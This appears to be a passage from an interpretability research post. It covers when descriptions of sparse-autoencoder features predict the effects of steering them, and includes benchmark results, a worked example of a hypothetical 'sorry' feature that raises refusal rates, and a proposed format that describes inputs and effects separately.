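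Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should rely less on what features represent and more on reliably predicting what steering does. Their examples justify caution, but the examples were selected by hand, with only one 70-token continuation shown for each setting. Almost any small change to the activations might turn baseball into soccer, so a single continuation can't show that the change was specific to the tennis feature.

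### When descriptions do predict steering

AxBench, a standard benchmark for steering, uses a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. It combines the three ratings into one score, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table shows results that Arad and colleagues report for Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning, and prompting means asking the model to include the concept.

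| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with high output scores | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Filtering raised scores by 86 percent in one layer and 21 percent in the other, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features. They describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had reported for SAEs.

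In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reached scores close to LoRA's by improving the descriptions. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums rather than asking a model to read exemplars. Users of these forums tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, using a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a minimum output score.

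Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features that matched a tag well therefore tended to steer toward the tag's topic, even though the match was based only on inputs. This is good evidence that an accurate description of a feature's inputs can predict its effects.

The scoring may explain part of this success. A feature counted as predicting a tag only if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold of 5 percent or higher. A feature for one word would rarely qualify, so the method favors features that stay active throughout a text on one topic.

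The result covers only the best matches, and the concepts are topics, which are easier to tag and recognize than activities such as refusing. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, while the benchmark's creators had used one strength for all, but prompting still worked better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several tasks and steering methods and found that choosing features only by how well their activity predicts a behavior is not the best way to steer.

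### Why steering can't settle a description

Raising a feature could make a model refuse even if the feature does not represent refusing. For example, a feature that only promotes the word "sorry" could cause refusals, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input, and the model then continues as texts with "sorry" usually continue.

Suppose a chatbot starts 10 percent of its replies with "sorry". It refuses in 80 percent of those replies and in 5 percent of the others. Its refusal rate is

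0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

Now suppose that steering makes 90 percent of replies start with "sorry" and changes nothing else:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 72.5%

The refusal rate rises by 60 percentage points, though the feature only promotes a word. Similarly, a feature for "wait" could make a model recheck its work, and even improve its answers, without doing any of the checking. Galichin and colleagues obtained longer traces and better answers by steering, but this is one reason those results don't show that their features represent reasoning.

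Researchers could also steer the feature while preventing the model from writing "sorry". In the example, the refusal rate would then fall to about 5 percent, whereas a feature that promotes refusing in other ways should still raise it. Blocking one word isn't conclusive, because the model might write "unfortunately" instead. In another experiment, researchers could start the reply with "sorry" without steering. If this caused as many refusals as steering does, the word alone could explain the effect.

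Steering also needs a comparison with other features, since any strong push can disrupt a model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a set of three features with unrelated sets that push the model equally hard. Strongly lowering the three features made the model write placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples. One unrelated set damaged the output far more but produced no placeholders, so the placeholders weren't just a sign of damage.

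A feature's effect can vary with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. If raising a "sorry" feature caused refusals in a chatbot and apologies in letters, a description of its effect would need to include both.

### What a description should state

A description that covers both inputs and effects needs a separate statement for each, along with the texts that support it. For the invented feature, it might look like this:

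| | Description |
|---|---|
| Active on | "Sorry", more strongly in refusals; tested on chatbot logs and letters |
| Effect when raised | More refusals, even when the model can't write "sorry"; tested only on chatbot prompts |
| Effect when removed | Not tested |

Keeping the statements separate seems to do little harm. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, simply joining the descriptions from exemplars and from effects worked best on the test of effects, although a single description written from all the evidence was generally better on the test of inputs.

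Labelers can already collect evidence about both a feature's inputs and its effects. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a labeler that can look up the tokens a feature promotes and steer the feature before writing its description. Counting refusals in a company's logs requires the statement about inputs, while making a chatbot refuse less often requires the one about effects.
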